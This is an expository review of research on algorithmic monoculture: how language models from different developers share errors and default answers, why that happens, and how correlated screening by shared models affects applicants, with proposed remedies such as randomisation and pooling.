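The main objection to these findings is that some questions would mislead anyone, so two models can make the same mistakes even if they have nothing in common except the test. Suppose two models always get half the questions in a test right because they are easy, and each model has an independent 50% chance on each of the other questions. Each scores 75%. They miss the same 12.5% of the questions, twice what their scores would predict, and the chance-corrected agreement between their records of right and wrong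 answers is 0.33.

The measure used by Kim and colleagues avoids this problem because it includes only questions that both models missed. But it has a related one. If a question has one tempting wrong option, most solvers who don't know the answer will pick it, and their errors will match.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested the objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, using data from the same two leaderboards. They used a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, and predicts from these how often the model should be right. They applied it to each answer option separately to account for tempting wrong options. Then they checked whether pairs of models still agreed more than predicted. On Helm, the excess agreement shrank greatly for most pairs, and for some it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

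This doesn't settle the matter, because the difficulty estimates come from the models under test. If all the models share a blind spot, the method attributes their shared mistakes to the difficulty of the questions. Jo and colleagues showed that this happens. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models appeared almost unrelated, and the correlation emerged only as they added models from other companies. Forty random forests (a simpler kind of prediction program) that predicted people's incomes also appeared unrelated until the researchers added other kinds of program. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can account for any pattern of agreement, so researchers need grounds other than fit to decide which explanations to allow.

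They conclude that Helm can't show whether its models are truly alike, because the 72 models in their version differ mainly in overall accuracy. HuggingFace has 451 models from many more contributors, and some shared structure remained there. The models fell into two clusters that did not correspond to overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects, but better matched the models' origins, such as a common contributor, family or development process. Goel and colleagues' own check suggests the same for the trend with capability, since similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions.

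Mistakes in the answer key can also make models appear to share errors. If the key is wrong and two models are right, the test counts their answers as matching errors. This affects accurate models most, because they make few real errors and the false ones are a larger share of the total. Suppose 3% of the answers in a four-option key are wrong and the models are independent. Two models that know 60% of the answers will match on about 36% of the questions that the key says both missed, hardly more than the one third expected by chance. Two models that know 92% will match on about 80%. Part of the apparent link between accuracy and shared error could therefore come from mistakes in the key. Such mistakes can't explain a case like the Google and Writer models, which matched on nearly all of the 22% of questions that both missed, unless more than a fifth of the key is wrong.

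Estimation questions offer another check because they have no answer options that could draw models to the same wrong choice. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compares 15 small models on questions answered with a rough number. Across the 105 pairs of models, average errors per question had a correlation of 0.83, or roughly 0.65 after adjustments that limit the influence of extreme cases. An audit found possible mistakes in the answers to 5.5% of the questions, but removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. If the errors vary by about the same amount from model to model, a correlation of 0.65 means that averaging all 15 models reduces error about as much as averaging one and a half independent ones. The study could not separate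 shared knowledge from peculiarities of the questions, so the objection about question difficulty still applies to part of the correlation.

How much the objection matters depends on the purpose. Raw agreement is the relevant figure for counting simultaneous failures, since a patient misdiagnosed by two models is no better off if any other model would have made the same mistake. A buyer deciding whether to pay for a second supplier needs to know what a different model would get right. For that decision, the raw figures of 60% and 42% probably overstate how much the models themselves contribute to the shared errors, though nobody can yet say by how much.

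### Questions with no right answer

When a prompt has many acceptable answers, hard questions and wrong answer keys can't explain why models agree. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked models to name things such as a tree, a tool or a cheese in one word. Its third version, from October 2026, covers 105 models from more than 20 developers, with 96 prompts asked eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees and "hammer" 95% of the tools. When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of responses. Models that didn't give the most common answer mostly gave the same second choice. For example, "mustard" made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup.

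People also have favourite answers, but weaker ones. In 20 categories for which Parikh had comparable human data, the top answer made up an average of 69% of responses among models and 36% among people. Only 31% of people named an oak first. The comparison is rough, because the people were American students around 2004, listing as many examples as they could. A broader group of people would probably have varied more, which would widen the gap.

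The census shows that models from competing companies share defaults, more strongly than people do, on questions where neither a correct answer nor the difficulty of the question would push them toward the same response. It is harmless for a thousand chatbots to name the oak when asked for a tree, and the census doesn't show that models also share defaults about loans or diagnoses.

It is less clear whether models are growing more alike. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, gave open-ended prompts to 68 model versions from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and measured the distances between answers from different providers' models. For lists of unusual uses for everyday objects, the average distance fell from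 about 0.50 to below 0.40. For a more varied set of real users' requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. They randomly selected which model represented each provider 1,000 times, and the distance fell on both tasks every time.

However, embeddings can exaggerate how similar two answers are. An influential 2025 study treated an embedding similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas also passed this threshold, merely because they responded to the same prompt. Pairs in the 2025 study passed it two to three times as often, so there was still some convergence.

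Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, followed five families of openly available models from 2024 to 2026 and compared their texts on 25 measures, including meaning, vocabulary, grammar and layout. Embeddings showed different models converging, but 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly showed them diverging. Qiu and colleagues describe the models' current texts as similar in meaning but different in wording. This difference matters little for shared mistakes, because a false statement does the same damage however it is phrased.

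The census gives little support to a general trend toward convergence. Later releases of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen gave more conventional answers, but several of the newest Claude models gave less conventional ones. When Parikh compared models of similar size, release order had no clear overall effect. Convergence over time is therefore better established for the ideas in some creative tasks than for language models in general.

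### Where the likeness comes from

Researchers have proposed four main causes: developers train on much the same web text, they train on other models' outputs, they tune their models towards similar preferences, and capable models come to represent the world internally in similar ways. Experiments that change how a model is trained have so far mostly changed the later stages of training. They also study answers to open-ended prompts, so applying their results to mistakes in exams or credit decisions is an extrapolation.

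In the first stage, pretraining, a developer trains a base model to predict text from an enormous collection. The developer then fine-tunes the model on examples of instructions and good answers. Preference training usually follows, in which the model learns which of two answers people or other graders prefer. Many developers finish with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers.

**Preference training** seems to add little similarity in the open models that researchers can inspect stage by stage. Parikh tested the versions of OLMo 3.1 32B that its developer publishes from each training stage. The base model gave the census's most common answer 23% of the time. This rose to 54% after fine-tuning and 58% after preference training, then was 57% after reinforcement learning. In another model, Tülu 3 8B, preference training slightly reduced the similarity. Fortier, Chen and West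 (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, likewise found that one model's repeated answers were already much alike after fine-tuning and became only modestly more so later. These comparisons show what each stage adds to a given model, but the companies behind the leading commercial models do not publish versions from each stage, and their preference training may do more.

Part of the jump at fine-tuning appears only because base models have not yet learned to answer questions. Parikh avoided this problem by looking at the probabilities the base models gave to the most popular answers in each category. The base models already ranked the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance.

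Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama base model on 950 general examples, plus 30 metaphors about unrelated topics to teach it the format. They then asked it for metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. For four of the five topics, the model had a clear favourite, such as a river for time, although none of the favourites appeared in the fine-tuning examples. When the researchers added a single example that used the favourite, that metaphor appeared in 48% to 92% of the answers. When they instead added a single example that compared time to a sandwich, the model still called time a river. It began using the implausible comparison only after five to seven repetitions.

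Fine-tuning thus brings out and strengthens the base model's existing leanings more easily than it creates new ones. Fortier and colleagues infer that the similarity between models begins in pretraining. This makes overlapping web text the most plausible common source, but the evidence is indirect. A direct test would pretrain otherwise identical models on separate bodies of text and compare their mistakes, which neither Fortier and colleagues nor Parikh did. Models also don't simply repeat the most common word. Their favourite answer was the one that occurs most often in ordinary text in only 14 of the census's 96 categories. For example, "potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of the 828 vegetable answers.

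**Training on other models' outputs** could pass one model's habits directly to another. Patel and colleagues say their analysis can't exclude this hidden link between providers. The evidence so far is limited. The OLMo base model never produced "serendipity" in 199 attempts, but after fine-tuning the word was its most frequent answer, at 14%. Parikh found the word in 395 of 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, and an artificial random-word tool in those examples returned it more often than any other word. This is a correlation, and later training brought the word's share back down to 2%. Training on other models' outputs also needn't make models alike. DeepSeek trained two models partly on reasoning written by other models, yet one gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories while the other was the third most unusual model in the census.

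The metaphor experiment is also relevant to this cause, though it was designed for another purpose. A different model, Claude, wrote the metaphors that Fortier and colleagues added. A single example had little effect unless the base model already tended towards that metaphor, but a few repetitions were enough to implant even the sandwich metaphor. Copying a rival's outputs at scale could therefore plausibly transfer its peculiarities, including its errors. Parikh proposes testing this directly by fine-tuning the same base model with and without the suspect examples.

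**Converging internal representations** are the most ambitious explanation. A model turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) holds that as models grow, their representations approach a single statistical picture of reality, even when one model learns from text and another from images. If so, switching to another company's model, or even to a different kind of model, would offer less and less protection against shared mistakes.

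*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that much of the apparent convergence in how models represent inputs came from how researchers measured it. Larger models represent each input as a longer list of numbers, and with a fixed sample of inputs, many standard similarity scores rise with the length of the lists even for unrelated models. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 10-layer models have 100 pairs of layers that could match by chance, while two 40-layer models have 1,600.

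To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that the two models' representations no longer corresponded, repeated the comparison many times, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. The overall convergence largely disappeared. Models still tended to place the same items close to one another, but they didn't agree on the distances. Comparing each item's nearest neighbours is less prone to false positives, because the overlap expected by chance depends only on the number of neighbours and the sample size. With ten neighbours among 1,000 items, that overlap is about 1%, regardless of the model's size.

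*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) accepts the finding but points out that the contrast between neighbours and overall shape is hard to interpret, because the two measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. Two models that both group a rare disease with a common one might well confuse the diseases in the same patients, but Gröger and colleagues compared representations, not mistakes, so their results can't show how often that happens.

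## Repeated rejection when many institutions use similar models

Suppose a qualified applicant applies to ten employers, and each employer's model wrongly rejects 20% of people like her. On average she will get two wrongful rejections, whether or not the models share their errors. If the errors are independent, all ten employers will reject her about one time in ten million (0.2^10). If all ten use the same model, they will all reject her one time in five.

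An applicant can be rejected everywhere even if the employers' models aren't identical. If one qualified applicant in twenty has something on her record that all ten models misread, such as a career break, about 5% of qualified applicants will be rejected by every employer, even if the models' other errors are independent. The correlation between any two employers' errors is then only about 0.21. Kim and colleagues, whose tests included screening résumés, found that different language models were more closely correlated with one another than with the right answers.

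In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers use the same or very similar algorithms. Researchers named it by analogy with farms that grow a single crop, and they call the opposite a polyculture. Their main worry for applicants is outcome homogenization, in which the same person receives the same outcome, often a bad one, from many decision-makers.

### How a more accurate algorithm can worsen hiring

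*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that sharing an algorithm can lead employers to make worse hires, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces. Employers who accept some unfairness to individuals in exchange for better hires may therefore end up with worse ones.

In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can observe it. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use a shared algorithm. The human evaluators are equally accurate and err independently. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but if both firms use it, they receive the same ranking. The firms hire in random order. The first takes the top candidate on its list, and the second takes the highest-ranked candidate remaining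 on its own list.

Rankings contain errors, which Kleinberg and Raghavan describe in two ways. One adds random noise to each candidate's value and ranks the results, so that greater accuracy means less noise. The other, called the Mallows model, makes a ranking less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. The Mallows model is simple enough to work through by hand. Take three candidates worth 2, 1 and 0. For a human evaluator, let each wrongly ordered pair halve a ranking's probability, which means that the best candidate comes first 57% of the time. For the algorithm, let each wrong pair multiply the probability by 0.46, which raises that figure to 60%. The average value of a firm's hire is then:

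| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

A firm gets a better hire on average by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it. The average quality of each firm's hire is then 1.236, lower than the 1.241 it would be if neither firm used the algorithm.

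The loss has two sources. First, a firm with a better ranking more often takes a good candidate before its rival can, and it has no reason to consider this harm to the rival. Second, when both firms use the same list, an error in it affects both hires. If the algorithm ranks the best candidate last, neither firm hires her, whereas a second evaluator might have noticed her. In the example, the best candidate goes unhired 12.7% of the time when the firms share the algorithm and 11.6% when they use separate evaluators.

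Kleinberg and Raghavan's general proof needs two conditions:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings have different people at the top, the top person on either list is still better on average than the second person on that list.
- A firm that hires second does better on average if its rival used a less accurate ranking.

If the algorithm and a human evaluator rank candidates equally accurately, the condition on top candidates means that a firm hiring after a rival that used the algorithm would rather use its own evaluator. If the algorithm is far more accurate, the firm would rather use the algorithm too. At some accuracy in between, the firm is indifferent. At that accuracy, the total value of the two firms' hires when both use the algorithm equals the value of a human evaluator's pick when hiring first plus the value of a human evaluator's pick when hiring after the algorithm.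 If both firms use human evaluators instead, the first value is the same, but the second is higher by the condition on weaker competition, because the later pick now follows a human's. The total is therefore higher without the algorithm. Making the algorithm slightly more accurate gives each firm a definite reason to adopt it, even though the total would still be higher if neither did.

The Mallows model always satisfies both conditions. Noise from a normal distribution, or from a Laplace distribution, which produces extreme errors more often, satisfies them when there are three candidates. Some other kinds of noise do not. In the Plackett–Luce model, the next name on a shared list is on average exactly as good as the top remaining name on a fresh list, so sharing does no harm. With 15 candidates and Laplace noise, Kleinberg and Raghavan found a case in which a firm does better by copying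 its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate ranking of its own.

The effect also seems to be small. In the example, it occurs only if the algorithm ranks the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, a firm has no reason to adopt the algorithm after a rival does, and above it, firms make better hires even when they share the algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan give a case with a loss of about 4%, but the average candidate in that case has a value of zero, which makes any loss look larger in percentage terms. With three firms, they found average values of 0.551 and 0.552.

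Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when self-interested firms choose their own sources of advice, the people they hire are worth at least half as much in total as those hired under the best possible choice of sources. This holds for any number of firms and sources, provided that no candidate has negative value and every source is at least as likely to put two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. A source with a strong bias against some group can violate the second assumption, and if sources violate it badly enough, the loss has no limit.

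### When the number of jobs is fixed

The ten-employer example assumes that employers never run out of jobs. If their errors are independent, a qualified applicant gets about eight offers but can take only one. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) studies a market with more applicants than jobs. Each firm makes an offer to everyone whose estimated value is above a cut-off, applicants accept the offer they like best, and the cut-offs settle where all the jobs are filled. The number of people without a job is therefore the same in a monoculture as in a polyculture.

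Whether firms share a model affects which applicants get no offer. In a monoculture, all firms use the same estimate of each applicant, so those above the cut-off get an offer from every firm and take their first choice, while the rest get none. In a polyculture, each firm makes its own estimate, and an applicant needs only one to be high enough. Because applicants have more chances to clear the cut-off, it has to be higher, and many end up at firms they like less. Applicants as a group do better in the monoculture, measured by how highly they rank the firms they join.

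Firms do better in the polyculture. As the number of firms grows, an applicant's highest estimate becomes a reliable guide to her true value, much as a student's best result on many tests can reveal her ability, and nearly all the jobs go to the strongest applicants. This depends on very large errors being rare. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that if such errors are common, the highest estimate mostly reflects luck and hiring approaches a lottery.

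An able applicant whom the shared model underrates loses a job she would almost certainly have got in a polyculture, where firms use different models, and a weaker applicant whom the model overrates gets the job instead. Applying to more firms doesn't help her, because they all have the same estimate of her ability. Applying widely is useful in a polyculture, but this favours people who can submit many applications. Peng and Garg note that students who sent 15 or more applications through the Common App, an American college admissions system, were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school.

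Loans are closer to the original example, since a bank can usually lend to everyone who meets its standard. If ten banks make independent errors, almost every qualified borrower can get a loan from at least one of them, but if the banks share a model, all ten refuse the same fifth of qualified borrowers. Independent errors also give unsuitable borrowers ten chances, however. If each bank wrongly accepts 20% of them, 89% will find at least one willing lender, compared with 20% if the banks share a model.

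Even with a fixed number of jobs, a monoculture could be worse if the same people lost out every year. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that it would be, because a decent algorithm responds to new qualifications and recent performance. A polyculture can also keep excluding the same person. For example, suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. Each firm hires its favourite, so B is not hired. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B is still not hired.

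They give more weight to the argument that an algorithm that learns only from the people it selects gets no evidence that it was wrong about those it rejects. In their simulations, users of one shared body of information repeatedly chose whichever of two options looked better so far. They failed to identify the better option more often than users divided into separate groups, some of which happened to keep trying it. A shared hiring model could likewise keep undervaluing a kind of applicant that no employer hires.

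### What tests of real systems have found

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested an early version of this concern in *Picking on the Same Person*. They compared how often every system failed the same person with how often that would happen if the systems failed independently. Systems that shared training data failed the same people more often. Results were mixed for systems built on the same foundation model, so sharing a model doesn't by itself show that applicants will get the same answer everywhere.

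In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups and colleagues (2023) studied commercial services for analysing text, images and speech. The study covered nine services, 11 datasets and 1.7 million data points from 2020 to 2022, according to *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), an article from Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI. In every setting, the services all succeeded or all failed on the same case more often than they would if their errors were independent. When one service improved, it did so mainly on cases that its competitors already handled correctly, so the number of cases that every service got wrong fell less than expected.

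Toups and colleagues found that hard cases, as measured by human disagreement and human error, explained only part of this pattern. In a set of 656 images of skin conditions, three models gave the same outcome more often than expected for darker skin and slightly less often than expected for lighter skin. Two dermatologists who rated the same images showed no such difference between skin tones. The services studied are several generations old, so the study is now better evidence that the pattern can occur than of how common it is.

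*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence from real applicants. It uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants with online games. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from people chosen at random from its database. The models recommended rejecting 41.8% of applications on average.

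Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% received no recommendation. If each application had failed independently at the average rate, about 0.016% would have received none. This comparison is rough because some positions are harder to get than others. However, Bommasani and colleagues accounted for each position's rejection rate and still found that more people were rejected everywhere they applied than expected by chance, however many applications they made. Very few of these applicants were assessed with exactly the same model at two companies, but pymetrics reused each person's game results for 330 days, so different models were applied to the same performance.

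Bommasani and colleagues compared this with an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American employers. Rejections by different employers looked independent in that experiment, but the economists had deliberately made their fictional applicants equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and even perfect models would reject the weakest of them repeatedly, so the contrast is weaker evidence than it seems. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of ability, so they can't say how much of the 4% was error. Their result shows that the rejections are correlated, but how much of the correlation to attribute to the models depends on how much one thinks independent judges would have agreed. The same is true of the test questions that Jo and colleagues analysed.

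They also found that combining results across employers hid racial differences. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, which meets the American guideline that a group's rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. But for 10.6% of positions, the rate for Black applicants fell significantly below that threshold, and 30.7% of Black applicants had applied for at least one of these positions.

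To test whether rejected applicants would have succeeded elsewhere, pymetrics ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models at the researchers' request. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. When the researchers limited each person to positions linked to their own choices through shared applicants, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent. For these applicants, correlated screening meant a longer search rather than permanent exclusion. A long search can still be harmful, though, and a recommendation only gets an application in front of a recruiter.

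All these studies looked for too much agreement among models. Other researchers worry about too little. Equally accurate models can reach different conclusions about the same person, which is called model multiplicity, so the outcome depends on an arbitrary choice of model. Gorecki and Hardt tested both concerns in *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025), using 50 language models, six prediction tasks and four versions of each prompt. The models resembled one another, but few people were rejected with no alternative. Rewording the prompt changed some of a single model's predictions.

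This implies that applicants can usually get accepted somewhere even when models are similar, provided that institutions actually use a variety of models and prompts. The study tested available models and did not measure which ones employers and banks have bought. Someone who can apply to institutions that use many different models is far more likely to be accepted by at least one than someone whose three local lenders all bought the same product with the same standard prompt. Systematic exclusion could therefore be rare across the 50 models and still common in a particular town or trade.

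### Leaving some decisions to chance

Institutions that use the same model could still make their decisions less alike by randomising some of them. The philosopher Kathleen Creel has proposed this for résumé screening. As Hedden and Raghavan present her argument, people whom every employer screens out could reasonably object to the system if a cheap alternative would leave fewer people in that position.

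Suppose each employer in the ten-employer example picks at random 5% of the applications its model rejects and has a person read them. The chance that at least one employer reads a qualified applicant's application after the shared model rejects it is then 40%, and the share of qualified applicants whom nobody considers falls from 20% to 12%. The employers must draw separately, because the share would fall only to 19% if the supplier made one draw for all of them. An employer whose model rejects 800 applications has to read 40 of them.

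The objection to randomisation is that it sacrifices accuracy. Most of the 40 extra applications will come from people the model was right to reject. If the number of jobs is fixed, anyone hired this way displaces someone with a higher score, who probably had a better claim to the job. Defenders of randomisation draw on the philosopher John Broome, who thinks fairness requires a weighted lottery, in which people with stronger claims get better odds but everyone has some chance. Hedden and Raghavan find this far from obvious, and add that a system with lotteries isn't automatically closer to Broome's ideal. If two candidates ought to have chances of 90% and 10%, choosing the stronger one comes closer to that than tossing a coin.

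The loss of accuracy depends on who enters the lottery. Scores hardly distinguish between candidates just above and just below a cut-off, so a draw among them loses little accuracy. It also protects them from repeated rejection: if ten institutions each held a separate draw with even odds, all ten would reject a given borderline candidate only once in 1,024 times. But such a draw does nothing for a good candidate whom the shared model mistakenly ranks near the bottom. To give her a chance, institutions would have to include the bottom of the list, where most of the unsuitable candidates are.

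Randomisation also adds variety without adding new information about the candidate, which independent evaluators do provide in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model. Institutions could instead choose different models of equal quality. There are nearly 3.3 million ways to pick 10 people from 25 who are equally qualified, so in principle institutions could make very different choices without hiring anyone worse. However, *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that using a set of equally good models may reduce homogenised outcomes less than supporters expect.

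Hedden and Raghavan suggest pooling information instead. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that all used the average of their separate estimates hired slightly better people than firms that each used their own, and both did better than firms with a single shared estimate. Pooling would reduce the number of people misjudged, but every firm would make the same errors about those who remained. Somebody would also have to pay for all the separate estimates first.

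### How far training can reduce joint error

Employers may have to train their models on the same data. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, asked whether one dataset can produce several models that are each accurate but seldom all wrong about the same person. They compared these with models trained on separate datasets, which make errors independently. If each of those models is wrong about a given person with probability q, then k of them are all wrong with probability q^k.

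Missing information provably limits how much adding models can reduce repeated rejection. If a group of qualified people makes up one in 1,000 of the population, a random dataset of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing none of them. Models trained on such a dataset have no evidence that sets these people apart, so all the models may reject them, and training more models on the same records won't help. Reducing the chance that a dataset omits the group to 1% takes about 4,600 records, and reducing it to 0.1% takes about 6,900. In general, for the hardest cases, reducing the chance of joint error to γ requires multiplying the data by an amount proportional to log(1/γ).

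Other errors come from the training process, which often includes random choices. If a different set of choices would have led to the right answer about a person, training again on the same data may correct the mistake. Cohen and colleagues prove that this works for procedures with a property called pointwise replicability. If such a procedure runs on two datasets from the same population with the same random choices, it makes the same prediction about any given person with probability at least 1 − ρ. Provided that q is below one half, the probability that k models trained on one dataset are all wrong about the person is then at most

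(2q + √ρ)^k

for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of possible datasets. With ten models, q = 0.2 and ρ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.1%, and it holds for at least 90% of datasets. The theorem promises nothing about the other 10%, so the overall chance that all ten models reject a qualified applicant could still be about 10%. That is half the figure for a single shared model, but nowhere near one in ten million.

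Replicability also requires a lot of data, at least roughly in proportion to 1/ρ². Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend separate datasets unless there is some other reason to want replicability. Ten separate datasets take ten times the data and reduce the chance of joint error to q^10. For cases where no more data is available, they cite an earlier result on training one model on each half of the data. If some rule of the kind being learned fits the population perfectly, the chance that both models are wrong about a random person shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of records. In the worst case, the error rate of a single model trained on all the data can shrink more slowly, in proportion to (log n)/n. Each of the two models may be less accurate alone, so splitting the data is worthwhile only where a rejection by both is much worse than a rejection by one.

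These theorems deal with yes-or-no decisions, and Cohen and colleagues largely leave models that share a pretrained component to future work. If ten employers each adapt the same foundation model using their own hiring records, their data are independent only for the last stage of training, and any mistake from earlier training may remain in all ten models.

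## Whether people who use the same models come to judge alike

A mistake that remains in all ten employers' models keeps an applicant out of all ten jobs only if the employers act on the models' scores. Many organisations leave the final decision to a recruiter, a doctor or an analyst, who may check the model's answer, adapt it or ignore it. The similarity between models then matters only to the extent that people follow them, which tests of the models alone can't measure.

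### What a shared adviser does to a group

Suppose that everyone in a large group estimates the same quantity, consults the same model and settles on a weighted average of the two answers, giving the model weight w. Let the model's errors and each person's own errors have variance s², and let the model's errors be unrelated to anyone's own. Each person's final error then has variance [w² + (1 − w)²]s². If people's own errors have correlation r, averaging over the group leaves [w² + (1 − w)²r]s², because everyone shares the model's part. With s² = 1, the variances are:

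| Weight on the model | One person's error | Group average, r = 0 | Group average, r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Each person judges best by giving the model's judgment and her own equal weight, but if everyone does this, the average of the group's judgments becomes less accurate. Giving the model a quarter of the weight still helps each person, and it also helps the group if its members already shared some errors.

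Experiments differ on how much weight people give to AI advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which covers ten datasets, found that people seldom changed their minds when correct advice contradicted them. Its figures imply that advice raised people's accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 points when the AI was wrong. *The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026), a student prize essay, reports that a preprint by Shaw and Nave found much more deference among 1,372 participants. Correct advice raised their accuracy by 25 points, wrong advice lowered it by 14, and they followed the AI about 80% of the time even when it was wrong.

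People can also be selective about which AI advice they follow. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), legal reviewers mostly adopted the AI's correct recommendations, and they lost less accuracy by following wrong ones than they gained from the correct ones. Bennouna (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, analysed people who answered test questions with a chatbot's help. Their accuracy rose by 21 points, although they gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight a perfectly rational person would have.

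### Forecasters before and after ChatGPT

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) is the most direct attempt to trace shared errors from models to people. It uses Metaculus, a website that combines people's estimates of the probability of future events into a community forecast.

In the first of three studies, Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions that had since been resolved. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 across the three pairs, with a mean of 0.77. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Some models may have seen the answers in training, but the mean correlation was 0.78 after excluding the 154 questions where this was suspected. By the formula for the effective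 number, averaging the three models is worth about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones.

The 0.77 correlation is weaker evidence of shared quirks than it appears, because a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Suppose two people independently pick probabilities at random, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, for questions that are equally likely to end either way. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.8. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from a 2014 study. A fair comparison would need individual people's errors on the same questions.

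The second study tested whether the community had moved towards the models. It covered 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. For each one, Spiro compared the last community forecast before 1 November 2022 with the first after 1 February 2023. The forecasts did tend to move in the models' direction, with a correlation of 0.20 (p = 0.007). But forecasters learn from events, and a model that is roughly right will lie in the same direction as the truth. Spiro therefore estimated both influences together:

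Change in the community forecast = −0.015 + 0.061 × (outcome − earlier forecast) + 0.023 × (model forecast − earlier forecast)

Community forecasts clearly moved towards the outcome (p < 0.001), but their movement towards the models' forecasts was not statistically significant (p = 0.36). If the estimate of 0.023 is accurate, the community moved up about a quarter of a point more than events alone would explain when the models were 10 points above it. The spread of community forecasts did not change significantly either.

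This result does not rule out that the models had an influence. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.027 to 0.073. A reliable test would need about 500 questions. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled. Their average squared error was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model, so they had little reason to defer to one. The community forecast is a median that gives recent estimates more weight, and a minority who copied a chatbot would barely shift it. In addition, none of the three models existed in February 2023, so the study measured movement towards models that nobody could yet have consulted. Newer models have since replaced all three.

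In the third study, Spiro sorted questions into five subjects and compared where people and models tended to go wrong. If people were absorbing the models' biases, the two patterns should have become more alike. Instead, their correlation fell from 0.87 before ChatGPT to −0.28 afterwards. In technology, for example, people had overestimated the chance of a yes by 25 points, the same amount as the models, but later underestimated it by 8 points. The change in correlation was not statistically significant, and each correlation rests on only five pairs of numbers. The later period had 60 questions, eight of them about technology.

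Spiro takes the early resemblance as a sign that the models learned existing human biases from their training text. Five subjects are too few to establish this, but *Beyond AI advice* also suggests it. When the AI was wrong, people who had judged independently of it often made the same choice. If people and models do share errors, the table above is too optimistic, because it assumes that they don't. Bennouna shows that a person who overlooks such overlap counts the same evidence twice, and that a more capable AI can then make her less accurate. Trusting the AI too little may partly protect her from this.

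A randomized experiment gives better evidence of cause. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) had 991 people forecast six quantities, such as an exchange rate, with the help of a chatbot. One group's chatbot followed the methods of skilled forecasters, and another's was told to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events had happened. A control group used a weaker model that gave no forecasts. Compared with the control group, individual errors were 24% smaller with the first chatbot and 28% smaller with the biased one, but the groups' median forecasts were not consistently better or worse.

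One question, about Bitcoin's computing power, had distorted the comparison, apparently because many people misunderstood it. Schoenegger and colleagues repeated the analysis without it:

| Chatbot | Average individual error | Error of the group's median forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, no forecasts | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Good adviser | 0.40 | 0.11 |
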